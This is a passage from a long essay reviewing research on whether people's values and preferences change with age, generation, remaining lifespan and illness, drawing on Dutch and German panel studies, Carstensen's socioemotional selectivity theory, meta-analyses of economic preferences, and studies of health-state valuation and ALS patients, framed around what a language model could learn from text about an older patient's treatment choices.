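The general form of the problem is easy to write down. Suppose a score depends on all three quantities:

score = *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year + a constant

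Age − year + birth year is always zero, so for any number *k*, the weights *a* + *k*, *p* − *k* and *c* + *k* fit exactly as well as *a*, *p* and *c*. In the example, *k* = −0.5 turns the ageing explanation into the other one. Researchers can detect a sudden jump in one year, or a change that speeds up at a certain age, from the data. But they can't divide a steady trend among the three effects without an assumption, usually that one of the effects is zero or that something measurable, such as unemployment, stands in for the period.

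Anything that varies with age, including patience and generosity, raises the same problem. It also affects comparisons between language models and the World Values Survey, a large international survey. A model that answers like the young people in one round may resemble young people in general or only that generation.

### One Dutch panel, two conclusions

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, so it can at least show whether individuals change. The Dutch LISS panel started in 2008 with households drawn at random from the population register, and it lent a computer to those that needed one. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) analysed the 1,599 members who had answered the questions on values in all seven rounds up to 2020. They were 16 to 84 at the start. Leijen and colleagues ranked nine values by their importance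 to each person in 2008 and in 2020, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

| Generation | Born | People | Average age in 2008 | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 1925–1945 | 285 | 68 | 0.62 |
| Baby-boomers | 1946–1964 | 865 | 54 | 0.64 |
| Generation X | 1965–1979 | 343 | 37 | 0.56 |
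| Millennials | 1980–1992 | 106 | 21 | 0.48 |

The average importance of each value also changed most among Millennials, who came to care more about security and self-direction and less about stimulation and power. It hardly changed in the Silent generation, to which our patient would belong. Much as Inglehart's theory would suggest, each younger generation cared more about hedonism than the one before, and the importance each generation gave it did not change in twelve years. Leijen and colleagues concluded that differences in adults' values come mainly from generation, with some change as people age, mostly when they are young.

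Some of the instability is probably noise. Leijen and colleagues also checked whether people who rated a value higher than others did in one round still did so in a later one. The correlation averaged 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. Most of the drop from a perfect correlation had therefore appeared after a year, when few people can have rethought their lives. If the one-year drop is due only to people answering inconsistently, the underlying correlation over twelve years is about 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83, which is high.

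The Silent generation's average was also pulled down by a minority whose value rankings changed a great deal. The typical member changed very little, with a median correlation of 0.73, the highest of the four generations. Leijen and colleagues suggest that the nearness of death may have changed some people's priorities, or that cognitive decline made the questions harder to follow. Researchers can't tell from the rankings whether someone has reconsidered their life or no longer understands the questionnaire.

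Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed the same panel and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, many of whom had answered only once or twice, and ended their data in 2019 to exclude the pandemic. They found few differences between cohorts, except in hedonism, and some change within individuals across the age range. They report that the patterns in the two studies mostly agree, but in their model these patterns appear as effects of age, whereas in the earlier one they appeared as effects of generation.

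The two teams set up their models differently, which partly explains this. Leijen and colleagues measured each person's age relative to the average of her generation, so the 32 years between the average Baby-boomer and the average Millennial was treated entirely as a difference in generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included age itself alongside ten birth cohorts. They could do this because new members kept joining the panel, so people born at different times joined at the same age. But someone who joined at 40 in 2008 did so in different circumstances from someone who joined at 40 in 2018. Smallenbroek and Stanciu adjusted for unemployment and economic growth, but they acknowledge that other events, such as terrorist attacks, may still have affected the results. Both teams had a real version of the invented table above, and both read it in a reasonable way.

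The choice matters less for predicting any one person's values than the disagreement suggests. In Smallenbroek and Stanciu's analysis, age, sex, cohort, time in the panel and economic conditions together explained at most 6% of the variation in any value. A model given our patient's age and year of birth could still predict very little about how she ranks the values on Schwartz's list.

It would have even less information about independence in the sense that concerns her. The Dutch panel uses an older questionnaire by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, so researchers have to rebuild Schwartz's values from its items. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* discusses this task in detail. Leijen and colleagues built self-direction from "independent", "freedom", "self-respect" and "creative". It was the most stable of their nine values, which gives some support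 to the idea that our patient also prized independence at 40. Smallenbroek and Stanciu built it from "creative" and "wisdom", which have nothing to do with needing help to wash. Even "independent" may mean having one's own flat to a 25-year-old and getting out of the bath alone to an 80-year-old, and the survey would record the same answer for both.

### Germans from youth to middle age

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels that ran for longer. One surveyed 7,833 people from the general population between 1990 and 2016, though only 22% of them answered across the whole period. The other followed 242 supporters of the peace movement from 1999 to 2017. Almost everyone in both panels was born between 1965 and 1978.

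Because the participants were close in age, differences between generations can't explain the changes. But the narrow age range also means that age and calendar year rose together. They were about 30 to 43 when the financial crisis came in 2008, so a change at that point could come from the crisis or from approaching middle age.

In the general population, conservation and self-transcendence became more important between the early twenties and the mid-forties, while openness to change and self-enhancement became less important. The peace activists also moved towards conservation. Their openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 on a nine-point scale during their thirties, then returned to 4.76 by their mid-forties. Smallenbroek and colleagues speculate that careers and young families temporarily left them little room for adventure. They conclude that values keep developing in adulthood, contrary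 to Inglehart's view.

The general survey measured "conservation" by how important people considered a happy partnership and having children, so its rise between 21 and 35 may reflect little more than people starting families. The activists, however, answered questions about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and their score still rose from 4.67 to 5.16. The shift therefore doesn't depend entirely on the family questions, although the activists were not typical Germans.

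The Dutch data don't show whether Millennials changed most because they were Millennials or because they were 21, but these panels also help answer that question. The Germans in the general survey mostly belong to Generation X. When they were about 21, their answers on the four broad values correlated at only 0.35 to 0.55 with their answers two years later. In their forties, the correlations were 0.56 to 0.72, even over four years. The countries and questionnaires differ, but an earlier generation's values were also less stable at about 21, so youth is probably the better explanation.

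### Changes that broad values can hide

Averaging answers into broad values may lose some of what distinguishes older people. Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, tested this by trying to predict the ages of 80,814 people, aged 18 to 75, from their answers to an online quiz that told them which *Star Wars* character shared their values. Schwartz's four broad groups of values explained about 4% of the variation in age, the ten basic values about 10%, and the 20 separate questions about 12%.

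Questions about the same value were sometimes related to age in opposite ways. Showing respect and behaving properly both count as conformity, but with the other answers held constant, people who valued the first tended to be older and people who valued the second tended to be younger. A single conformity score therefore cancels out part of the difference. Writing is closer to the separate questions than to the broad scores, since a memoir is more likely to mention a rude shop assistant than "conformity", so text may preserve details of ageing that the standard surveys average out.

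The predictions were still poor for individuals. Given two people at random, a model that used all 20 questions picked the older one 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It was right about 81% of the time when the two were more than 35 years apart. The participants were also young, with an average age of 27.5, and some single years of age had only 25 people. Because each person took the quiz once, Gvirtz and colleagues can't tell whether any of these differences come from ageing or generation.

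### The people who drop out

Panel studies lose members over time, and among older people they lose the sickest. The 1,599 people whom Leijen and colleagues followed were only 24% of those who had answered the questions on values in 2008. Members of the Silent generation, who were about 80 on average in 2020, were included only if they could still fill in an online questionnaire that year. Anyone who had died, developed severe dementia or become too ill to take part was missing from the whole analysis, including its figures for 2008.

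So the finding that the oldest generation hardly changed applies to people who stayed fairly well. If our patient had joined this panel at 64 and stopped answering at 75 because of her heart, the analysis would have left her out. The people who dropped out may have changed no more than the others, but the design gives no way to check. Smallenbroek and Stanciu improved on this by keeping people who later dropped out, but they excluded everyone over 70, partly because very old people are hard to reach and the quality of their answers is uncertain. The German panels end in the participants' forties. Together, these studies contain almost no evidence about people becoming frail, although they contain a great deal about adults settling down.

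### Old ages that nobody has written about

Text can preserve differences between generations reasonably well. People born in 1920 wrote letters home during the Second World War and memoirs as grandparents, and much of that writing carries a date. A model could learn from it how members of one generation wrote at 25 and at 75, and how they differed from people who reached those ages later. It would often have to infer the writer's age, and the writing from old age would come mainly from people well enough to write, just as panel data from old age come mainly from people well enough to take part.

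The greater danger is that a model might mix up the generations. Someone who was a teenager in California during the Depression turned 82 in the early 2000s. Much of what people have written about being in one's eighties must describe that generation or earlier ones. A model that pools all of it could attribute to our patient a thriftiness that other people learned during the Depression. A model that kept track of when each text was written could avoid this mistake.

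Keeping track of dates won't help with people who are 40 now, because no text records their old age yet. What today's 80-year-olds write is a good guide to what today's 40-year-olds will want at 80 if ageing produces most of the differences between young and old. If generation produces them, it could be a bad guide, and in the invented example above it would be wrong by 20 points. Adding more text from the past would not settle this, since steady trends in old writing are as hard to attribute to ageing or generation as those in old surveys. The problem would affect, for example, a 40-year-old woman who asks a chatbot to help her write instructions for her medical care at 80.

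Text does not contain this information, and a model cannot recover it with any confidence. Lived experience doesn't supply it either. The woman of 40 has not lived through her own old age, and neither has her doctor. The 82-year-old patient knows what that age is like only for someone born in 1944. The younger woman will find out as she ages, and later models can learn from what her generation writes about it, if people who fall ill keep writing.

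## Experiments on age, time left and economic choice

Surveys struggle to separate the effects of aging from those of belonging to a generation. Older people also usually have less time left to live, and experiments can test the effect of time left separately from age. A researcher can ask a 40-year-old woman to imagine that she will die soon, or an 82-year-old woman to imagine that she has decades left, and see whether their preferences change.

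The psychologist Laura Carstensen has spent much of her career on this idea. Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles (1999), in *Taking time seriously*, set out what they call socioemotional selectivity theory, which goes roughly like this:

1. People have a sense of how much time they have left.
2. While time seems plentiful, they favour goals that pay off later, such as learning things and meeting new people.
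3. When time seems short, they favour goals that pay off now, mainly feeling well and being with people they are close to.
4. Older people usually have less time left, so on average they care more about close relationships and how they feel in the present.

In this theory, age matters only as a stand-in for time left. If that is right, a man of 25 who expects to die within a year should want much the same company as our 82-year-old patient.

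### Changing the time left without changing the age

The usual test is a single question in which people imagine that they have a free half hour and choose to spend it with a member of their immediate family, a recent acquaintance with whom they seem to have a lot in common, or a writer whose book they have read. Choosing the relative counts as preferring closeness, and either other choice counts as wanting to explore.

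Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, found that older people in the United States and Hong Kong preferred familiar social partners, while younger people did not. Older people no longer showed this preference when they imagined a long future, and younger people showed it when they imagined a short one.

Hong Kong's 1997 handover from Britain to China was also a real deadline. A year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar partners. Fung and colleagues found that both age groups had this preference two months before the handover, but only the older group had it a year afterward. Neither ageing nor generation can explain a preference that young people acquired and lost within about two years. But the handover did not shorten anyone's life, so the theory has to treat the end of a political era as a kind of ending. Ordinary anxiety might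 also make people want their families.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a more direct threat to life. Jiang and Carstensen (2023), in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, asked the half-hour question in four separate samples totaling 1,848 Americans. The table shows the percentage who chose the relative.

| Survey | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
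| May 2020 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021, vaccines available | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021, vaccines available | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The age differences were statistically significant in 2021 but not in 2020, and Jiang and Carstensen conclude that young people's preferences at the peak of the pandemic were indistinguishable from older people's. That is a little too strong, because combining the two surveys from each year gives a gap between the youngest and oldest groups of about 9 points in 2020 and 18 points in 2021. The gap seems to have been about half as large in 2020, not absent. They had no survey from before the pandemic, and they did not ask people how much time they thought they had left. The question also described the relative as someone the participant had "not recently seen", which was true of many relatives in April 2020. When one sample explained their choices, most people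 mentioned that family made them feel calm and protected, which is at least as consistent with fear as with a sense of having less time left.

Serious illness in young people is a harder test, because their lives may really be short. Carstensen and Fredrickson (1998), in *Influence of HIV Status and Age on Cognitive Representations of Others*, had people sort cards describing possible companions into groups that seemed similar. Older people relied more on how they expected to feel with each person. The researchers then repeated the task with young gay men of similar ages, some without HIV, some with the virus but no symptoms, and some with symptoms. The closer the men were to the end of life, the more their sorting resembled that of older people. But illness changes more than the time left. A man with symptoms may need looking after, which is a good reason to care about how a companion would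 make him feel.

Each of these studies has a different weakness, and the experiments with imagined futures avoid the problems of illness and fear. Their results count against the first premise of the case against learning values from text, that some preferences arise only from living through something. If a young person can acquire this preference by thinking about a deadline for a few minutes, it does not require decades of ageing. A deadline is also easy to put into words. Our patient could type that her cardiologist expects her to live about a year, and a model that had learned how people behave when time is short could infer that she may prefer an afternoon with her daughter to meeting somebody new.

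That inference would cover only a small part of what she wants, since it predicts only a choice of company for half an hour. A young person who imagines dying soon can also draw on years of feelings about relatives, which a model cannot.

Time left may not explain the whole pattern either. Rhesus macaques presumably don't think about how long they will live, but *Within-individual changes reveal increasing social selectivity with age in rhesus macaques* reports that individual monkeys concentrate on fewer and more important partners as they get older. Declining energy and weaker immune systems might be enough to make this worthwhile. However, *Social network shrinking is explained by active and passive effects* found that wild macaques' social networks shrank without the monkeys becoming more selective. If physical ageing also leads people to prefer familiar company, a statement about time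 left will omit part of the cause.

### Asking people how much time they feel they have

Most studies that measure people's time horizons use the Future Time Perspective scale, which Carstensen and Lang developed in 1996. People rate how much they agree with statements about the time and opportunities ahead of them, and older people reliably report a more limited future. According to the theory, this shorter horizon also helps to explain why older people tend to feel better emotionally than younger people despite their losses, because it leads them to focus on what feels worthwhile now.

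The results have often gone the other way. In *Limited Future Time Perspective Is Associated with Lower Emotional Well-Being*, Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen (2022) questioned 1,101 people aged 18 to 98 early in the pandemic, including 156 in assisted living facilities. People who saw their future as limited felt worse, whatever their age, and older people tended to feel better in spite of their shorter horizons. In *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge that several other studies failed to link a limited horizon with better well-being or with more attention to positive things. In *Thinking About Time Influences Emotional Experience Differently in Older and Younger Adults*, Chen, Growney and Carstensen (2023) contacted 190 people five times a day for a week and found no association between age and whether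 people were thinking about the past, present or future.

One possible explanation is that a limited future means different things at different ages. A 25-year-old who sees few opportunities ahead may be depressed, while an 82-year-old who sees few may be realistic. *Positivity in Younger and in Older Age* offers some support for this, because the relationship between participants' answers to a questionnaire on time perspective and their preference for positive faces differed between the two age groups.

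Carstensen's group has responded by changing the measure. *What's time got to do with it?* (2024) argues that existing questionnaires miss how much people appreciate the time they have left, and introduces a scale for it. Growney, Matteson and Carstensen (*Appreciation of Time and Emotional Well-Being in Adulthood*, 2025) gave the scale to 406 adults and found that appreciation statistically accounted for links between age and the outcomes they studied. The new scale may well be an improvement, but the theory is becoming easier to confirm. Fung and Fung (*Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, 2024) reviewed what researchers have counted as the emotional goals the theory predicts and found at least seven types, from feeling good to contributing to others. A researcher therefore has a fair chance of finding one that older people value more.

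The new measure also weakens the case that a model needs only a description of the patient's prospects. She can say in one sentence how long she expects to live. But she may have learned to appreciate that time from a husband's death or a bad year in hospital, and two people with the same prognosis could differ greatly in how much they have learned to appreciate it. She can still tell a chatbot that she treasures ordinary afternoons, but the chatbot could not infer this from her prognosis. The mixed results mostly concern well-being, though, and largely don't affect the findings on choosing company.

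### Lotteries, delays and effort

Economists study preferences more precisely by having people choose between sums of money. They have traditionally treated a person's attitude to waiting for a reward as stable, but Carstensen and Reynolds (2022) argue that it should change as the time they have left shrinks. Other researchers have used the same theory to predict that older people will take fewer risks, be less willing to wait for a reward and be more generous.

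Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested such predictions in *Aging and Economic Preferences* with four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They included only tasks in which people made choices about money. In a risk task, someone might choose between a certain $50 and a gamble on $100. A time task offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later, and people who value the later sum much less because of the delay are said to discount it steeply. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Effort tasks offer more money for harder work. A positive correlation in the table means the tendency increases with age.

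| Tendency | Correlation with age (*r*) | 95% confidence interval | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.02 | 39,832 |
| Discounting delayed rewards | −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.01 | 115,496 |
| Altruism | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 | 2,997 |
| Discounting rewards that take effort | 0.24 | −0.05 to 0.52 | 571 |

Squaring the correlation of 0.11 between age and altruism shows that age accounts for about 1.2% of the variation in how much people give. If two people were picked at random, the older one would be more generous about 53 or 54 times in 100. For delayed rewards, the shared variation is less than 0.2%. A model that ignored age would predict these choices almost as well as one that used it.

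A correlation near zero can mean that there is no effect or that there are too few data to find one. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. They set the threshold at 0.1 in either direction. Only risk and delay passed the test, although the abstract describes all four effects as trivial. Altruism was just outside the threshold, and the interval for effort is so wide that it includes both no effect and a large one.

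Early results on age and willingness to wait for money were unreliable. The first study, published in 1994, found a correlation of −0.72, which would mean that older people are far more patient. The second, in 2002, studied the Tsimane' people of the Bolivian rainforest and found a correlation of 0.30 in the opposite direction. The pooled estimate has stayed close to zero since. Contrary to the prediction, older people are very slightly more willing to wait. Perhaps the delays are too short for mortality to matter, or perhaps older people think of the later sum as something to leave to their grandchildren. About 90% of the studies used hypothetical payments, so their participants did not actually have to wait.

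Averages can also hide differences between tasks. Older people took slightly fewer risks when they stood only to gain (a correlation of −0.06). They also discounted rewards much more steeply when earning them took mental effort (an estimate of 0.47). There were only seven effort studies of any kind, so that figure could easily change. The result is still interesting because effort tasks are the only ones in which people give up something that ageing makes scarcer.

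### Whether older people are more generous

Other reviews have found larger age differences in generosity. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies compared people aged 60 and over with people aged 35 and under. The older group was more altruistic on average by 0.61 standard deviations (*g* = 0.61), which means the average older person was more altruistic than about 73% of the younger people. This analysis left out middle-aged people, which makes any trend with age look stronger and explains part of the contrast with Bagaïni and colleagues' result. Bagaïni and colleagues also found signs that studies of generosity were more likely to be published if they found an effect.

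Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Older Adults More Prosocial Than Younger Adults?*, pooled 46 studies and found a difference about half as large as the earlier one, *g* = 0.31. The difference depended on what people were giving. Older people shared more money and goods (0.53), but did not differ significantly from younger people in helping with tasks (0.11) or comforting others (−0.20). Researchers have rarely studied comforting, and the figure for it is weak evidence because it comes from a single study of 131 people.

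The age difference in giving was significant only in studies where the older participants had higher socioeconomic status than the younger ones. A retired homeowner gives up less than a student when each hands over $10, so the difference may reflect savings more than values. In one Swiss experiment where people could donate time instead of money, older people were less willing to donate than younger people, as one would expect of people with plenty of money and not much time. A model that learned from the research on donations that older people are generous would be wrong about what many of them would give.

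Generosity also depends on who receives it. Lu and Löckenhoff (2023), in *Age Differences in Social Discounting and Charitable Giving in a US Sample*, asked 426 Americans aged 18 to 96 how they would divide $100 with people at different social distances, from the closest person in their lives to a distant stranger. Older people's generosity fell more steeply with distance than younger people's. Lu and Löckenhoff had expected the opposite, because earlier studies, mostly in Asia, had found that older people were more generous to distant others. Average giving did not differ with age, so a single altruism score would not have shown this difference. Giving to charity did not differ with age either. These results contradict the claim that people grow more altruistic with age, but they fit Carstensen's theory rather well, because older people favoured those they were close to.

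### What people say about risk and what they do

Older people describe themselves as more cautious. In *Convergence of Age Differences in Risk Preference, Impulsivity, and Self-Control*, Tisdall, Frey and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of evidence about the same 148 people, aged 16 to 81. The participants filled in questionnaires about themselves, and people who knew them answered some of the same questions about them. The participants also did money tasks, including one in which each pump of a virtual balloon earned more money but might burst it.

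Tisdall and colleagues had 15 measures of risk-taking, impulsivity and self-control, including brain scans, and five background factors such as education and working memory. They analysed each measure while adjusting for every combination of those factors, which gives 15 × 2⁵ = 480 results. Both the participants and their acquaintances reported less risk-taking and impulsivity at older ages. Choices involving gambles or delayed rewards showed almost no age difference. In the balloon task, older people took more risk in about half of the analyses, mostly the ones that did not adjust for working memory. Some older participants may therefore have been struggling to keep track of the task.

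One explanation is that everyone expects older people to be careful and answers accordingly. Tisdall and colleagues checked whether acquaintances were just repeating a stereotype, and found that their ratings matched the particular person better than age and other demographic facts could explain. The acquaintances therefore knew something about the person, but an expectation about age could still have shifted all the ratings in the same direction. People's results on the money tasks vary from one occasion to the next, which makes any real age difference harder to detect, and the tasks agree poorly with one another.

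The other explanation is that the questionnaires and the tasks measure different risks. When our patient says that she takes fewer risks than she used to, she may be thinking of ladders, icy pavements and driving at night. She could be sincere and still bet as freely as her granddaughter in the balloon task. This matters for a model because people write about their caution far more often than about their choices between lotteries, so it has plenty of text from which to learn to portray older people as cautious. Whether that portrayal is mistaken depends on which risk the user has in mind.

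### Choices that money tasks leave out

Bagaïni and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis found different age effects for risks to health and risks to money. They also cite a 2016 study in which older adults discounted social and health-related rewards more steeply. Near-zero correlations for money are therefore poor evidence about medical decisions. The age difference may also be small in medicine. In Brunner-La Rocca and colleagues' trial, older heart-failure patients were only somewhat more willing than younger ones to give up time for better health.

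Our patient's decision has features that lotteries and delay tasks don't reproduce. Someone who loses $50 can earn it back or do without it, but if the treatment leaves her unable to dress herself, she will live with that every day. Choosing whether to wait a month for a larger payment also differs from deciding whether additional months of life are worth having, and none of the tasks measures preferences about how to die.

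Another problem is that generosity tasks such as the dictator game measure how much she would give, but she is troubled by how much help she will have to accept. She might share money readily with her daughter and still hate the thought of her daughter washing her. Researchers could ask older people how much help they would accept, from whom, and what they would give up to avoid needing it. The answers might differ with age much more than choices about money do, or they might depend mostly on whether the person has needed such help before.

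Like the panel studies, these experiments largely leave out people who already need help. Li and colleagues excluded studies of clinical populations, such as people with dementia, because they were interested in healthy ageing. Tisdall and colleagues recruited healthy volunteers who could safely go into a brain scanner, and the oldest was 81.

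## How illness and disability change what people prefer

Health economists have spent decades asking people with illnesses and disabilities how bad it is to have a condition such as arthritis or paralysis, because health services compare treatments partly by how much they improve people's lives. These surveys allow a fairly direct test of whether people who live with a condition value it differently from people who only imagine it.

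### Putting a number on a state of health

The usual method is the time trade-off, the kind of question that Brunner-La Rocca and colleagues put to heart-failure patients. In the version that Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) used in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, the state of health would last ten years and end in death, and the respondent settles on a shorter time *t* in full health that seems equally good. The value of the state is then

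value = *t* / 10

Someone who thinks seven years in full health are as good as ten years in the state gives the state a value of 0.7 (7/10). Full health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0. A variant of the task gives negative values to states that people consider worse than being dead. Multiplying a state's value by the years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years at 0.7 count as seven QALYs.

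Modest differences in these values can reverse a decision. Suppose our 82-year-old patient would live for 12 months without the treatment, in a state worth 0.8, and for 18 months with it, needing help to wash and dress. Suppose also that healthy people value the dependent state at 0.5, while people who live in it value it at 0.7. With these invented figures, the totals in months of full health are:

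- Declining: 12 × 0.8 = 9.6
- Accepting, at healthy people's value: 18 × 0.5 = 9.0
- Accepting, at the value from people who live in the state: 18 × 0.7 = 12.6

A chatbot would advise her to decline if it relied on healthy people's value, and to accept if it relied on the other value.

### How far patients and healthy people disagree

The real gap is smaller than that on average. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) is a meta-analysis of 30 studies that questioned both patients and other people, mostly members of the public. Patients gave higher values by 0.20 standard deviations, which puts the average patient above about 58% of the others. On the time trade-off, the difference was only 0.05, or six months out of ten years. That difference was 0.02 when both groups valued a written description but 0.24 when patients valued their own health, although the larger figure comes from just three comparisons.

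An earlier review, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006), found no significant difference even when patients valued their own health. Peeters suggests that the review may have erred by counting several estimates from the same people as independent. So a gap probably exists when people value their own health, but its size is quite uncertain.

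Patients and healthy people hardly disagree about written descriptions of illness, which suggests that being ill does little to change people's opinion of illness in general. They seem to disagree mainly about the patients' own lives, which contain a great deal that a description leaves out.

Krabbe and colleagues argue that much of the gap between patients' and the public's values comes from the method. They gave 48 people with cancer, 27 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 212 members of the Dutch public the same 17 descriptions of health states. Everyone ranked the states, placed them together on a thermometer-like scale, and then valued them one at a time by time trade-off. The groups ranked the states similarly, and their placements on the scale differed only moderately. The time trade-off produced large differences, with patients giving higher values to almost all the states. Krabbe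 and colleagues think this is because it measures how people feel about giving up years of life as well as how they feel about a state of health. The patients were also about 20 years older than the public, and ten years may not mean the same to someone aged 64 as to someone aged 44.

However, this is a weak test of what people learn from experience. The cancer patients had received their diagnosis only weeks earlier, and 40% reported no health problems on the study's questionnaire. The arthritis patients had lived with their symptoms for at least three years, but there were only 27 of them. The criticism of the time trade-off also matters less to our patient than to an economist who wants a pure measure of health. Our patient has to choose between time and independence, so she needs to know how people trade one for the other.

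In the time trade-off, the public took 0.10 off the value of a health state for some problems with self-care, such as washing and dressing. The arthritis patients, almost half of whom had such problems, took off only 0.02. But they took off more than the public for severe problems with mobility, about 0.52 compared with 0.46. These estimates are rough because there were so few patients, but they don't support a general rule that healthy people exaggerate how bad disability is.

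### Why they disagree

Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) review the main explanations in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*. One is that healthy people concentrate on what a condition would take away. Someone who imagines needing a carer pictures being helped in the bathroom and forgets that they would still read the newspaper and see their grandchildren.

Healthy people may also judge a condition by its onset rather than by the years that follow. When asked about blindness, they may think about going blind, which is usually much worse than having been blind for ten years. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020), a review of the arguments in 82 articles, quotes a name for this, the "Peak-Start Rule". People focus on the worst effects and the earliest ones, which often coincide. Heart failure tends to get worse, so its earliest effects are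 not its worst, and this explanation may not apply to our patient.

Adaptation is probably the best-known explanation for why patients value their health states more highly than healthy people do. People with a lasting condition develop new skills, change their habits and often change their outlook, and healthy people underestimate how much this will help. Helgesson and colleagues quote the example of a paralysed former cyclist who takes up aerobics in a wheelchair. If healthy people overlook adaptation, telling them about it should raise their valuations. Brazier and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public valued three states of rheumatoid arthritis, then valued them more highly after listening to recordings of patients explaining how they had adapted. In another study, 15 people valued 41 states five times over six months and discussed them as a group, without hearing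 from patients. Their valuations did not change significantly, but the group was too small to rule out a modest change.

The second premise of the case against learning values from text is that text does not fully convey the preferences people acquire through experience. The experiment with the recordings is evidence against this premise. The listeners didn't have arthritis, but they revised their valuations because of what patients told them, and a model could read a transcript of the same recordings. Brazier and colleagues caution that moving closer to patients' values doesn't prove that people are better informed, since they might simply have found the speakers likeable or brave.

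Some of the disagreement may come from people using the same words differently. An 82-year-old woman who calls her health good may mean good for her age. Brazier and colleagues mention a patient with a spinal cord injury who took a question about walking to include getting around in a wheelchair. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper on people who are aware but cannot show it by moving, cites research suggesting that shifts in how people use a scale cannot be the main explanation. The time trade-off avoids part of the problem, because a year is the same length for everybody. But it requires patients to imagine full health, which may be as hard for someone who has been ill for 20 years as imagining illness is for healthy people.

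The patients who answer surveys may also be the ones who are coping best. In a Swedish survey in which more than 45,000 people valued their own health, only 1.6% had any difficulty with self-care, according to Brazier and colleagues' figures. The people doing worst were probably the least likely to respond. This would raise the average value patients give their health even if none of them had adapted to their condition.

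Adaptation has limits. Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, points out that people find chronic pain and depression very hard to adapt to, and that people with depression value their health lower than the public does. Pain and depression are hard to ignore, whereas a wheelchair user can go for hours without thinking about the wheelchair. Age may matter too. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study, cites evidence that people who become disabled when young or old report steeper declines in life satisfaction than those who become disabled in mid-life.

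### People with ALS and the disability paradox

In 1999 the researchers Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger gave the name "disability paradox" to the finding that many people with serious disabilities say they live well. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* gives their main result, that 54.3% of their interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

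Pols and Limburg (2015), in *A Matter of Taste?*, think the paradox comes from misunderstanding what people are reporting. They interviewed 11 people in the Netherlands with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses people and kills half of them within three years of diagnosis, and used a colleague's material on 28 more. Some could no longer speak and answered by computer or in writing. All of them had a feeding tube through the stomach wall or faced a decision about one.

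Pols and Limburg found that when patients judged their lives, they mostly left out the disability and talked about the good things they still had, rather than weighing the good against the bad as Albrecht and Devlieger had suggested. One woman who could not get out of bed described the birthday party her children had given her. She thought her life was worse only when symptoms such as nausea or exhaustion spoiled everything else.

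This explains the high ratings convincingly, but it also makes them harder to use. A woman who treats being confined to bed as a given is rating how good her life is, not how much worse her disability makes it. The two answers can differ widely, and our patient needs both because she still has a choice.

The interviews also show preferences reversing. Before he needed a feeding tube, a patient called Piet had thought he would not want to go on if he had to have one. He had thought the same about a wheelchair, but by the time of the interview he was telling his wife, "Come on, give me a push, let's go out together!" Another man refused a tube until he choked so badly that his family thought he was dying, and then agreed within days. Pols and Limburg think he was responding sensibly to a new problem and his values had not changed. If they are right, a model could have predicted his decision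 from his values and symptoms. The loss of other wishes is harder to explain this way. One patient's wife said that when cycling becomes difficult enough, the wish to cycle goes away.

Patients also differed in ways an average would hide. One hated the thought of plastic sticking out of his body, while another dismissed the question. A painter who could now only draw dots was delighted to save hours on meals, but a man who depended on visiting nurses to connect his feeding bags spent that time waiting for them to arrive. Because the study was small and designed to find variety, it doesn't show how common each reaction is.

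The specialist who placed the tubes preferred to do it while patients were still fairly strong, but most patients put it off, and many of those who had the procedure late died within three months. By the time a patient knew from experience that he wanted a tube, it could be too late for one to help him much, whereas other patients' accounts were available to him earlier.

### What people want from treatment as their health changes

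People's ratings of their lives are only indirect evidence of what treatment they want. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* (González-González, Schmucker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 22 studies of older people with several chronic illnesses. Only 21% of those asked about life-sustaining treatment in general wanted it, but 67% of those asked about resuscitation would accept it, as would 48% of those asked about a ventilator. The questions described different situations, and some included unpleasant details, so a model could learn very different figures depending on which studies it read. Willingness to accept treatment fell when health was worse. Many of the people approached for these studies did not take part, and their preferences may have differed.

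Following the same people over time gives better evidence of change. In *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) tracked whether 5,646 older adults in a US panel had asked in their living wills for limits on treatment. Over several years, 700 of them (12%) changed their request. The odds of adding a limit were 3.77 times as high among people whose pain had worsened, which fits the evidence that pain is hard to adapt to. The 12% figure may be too low, since people can change their minds without changing their living wills.

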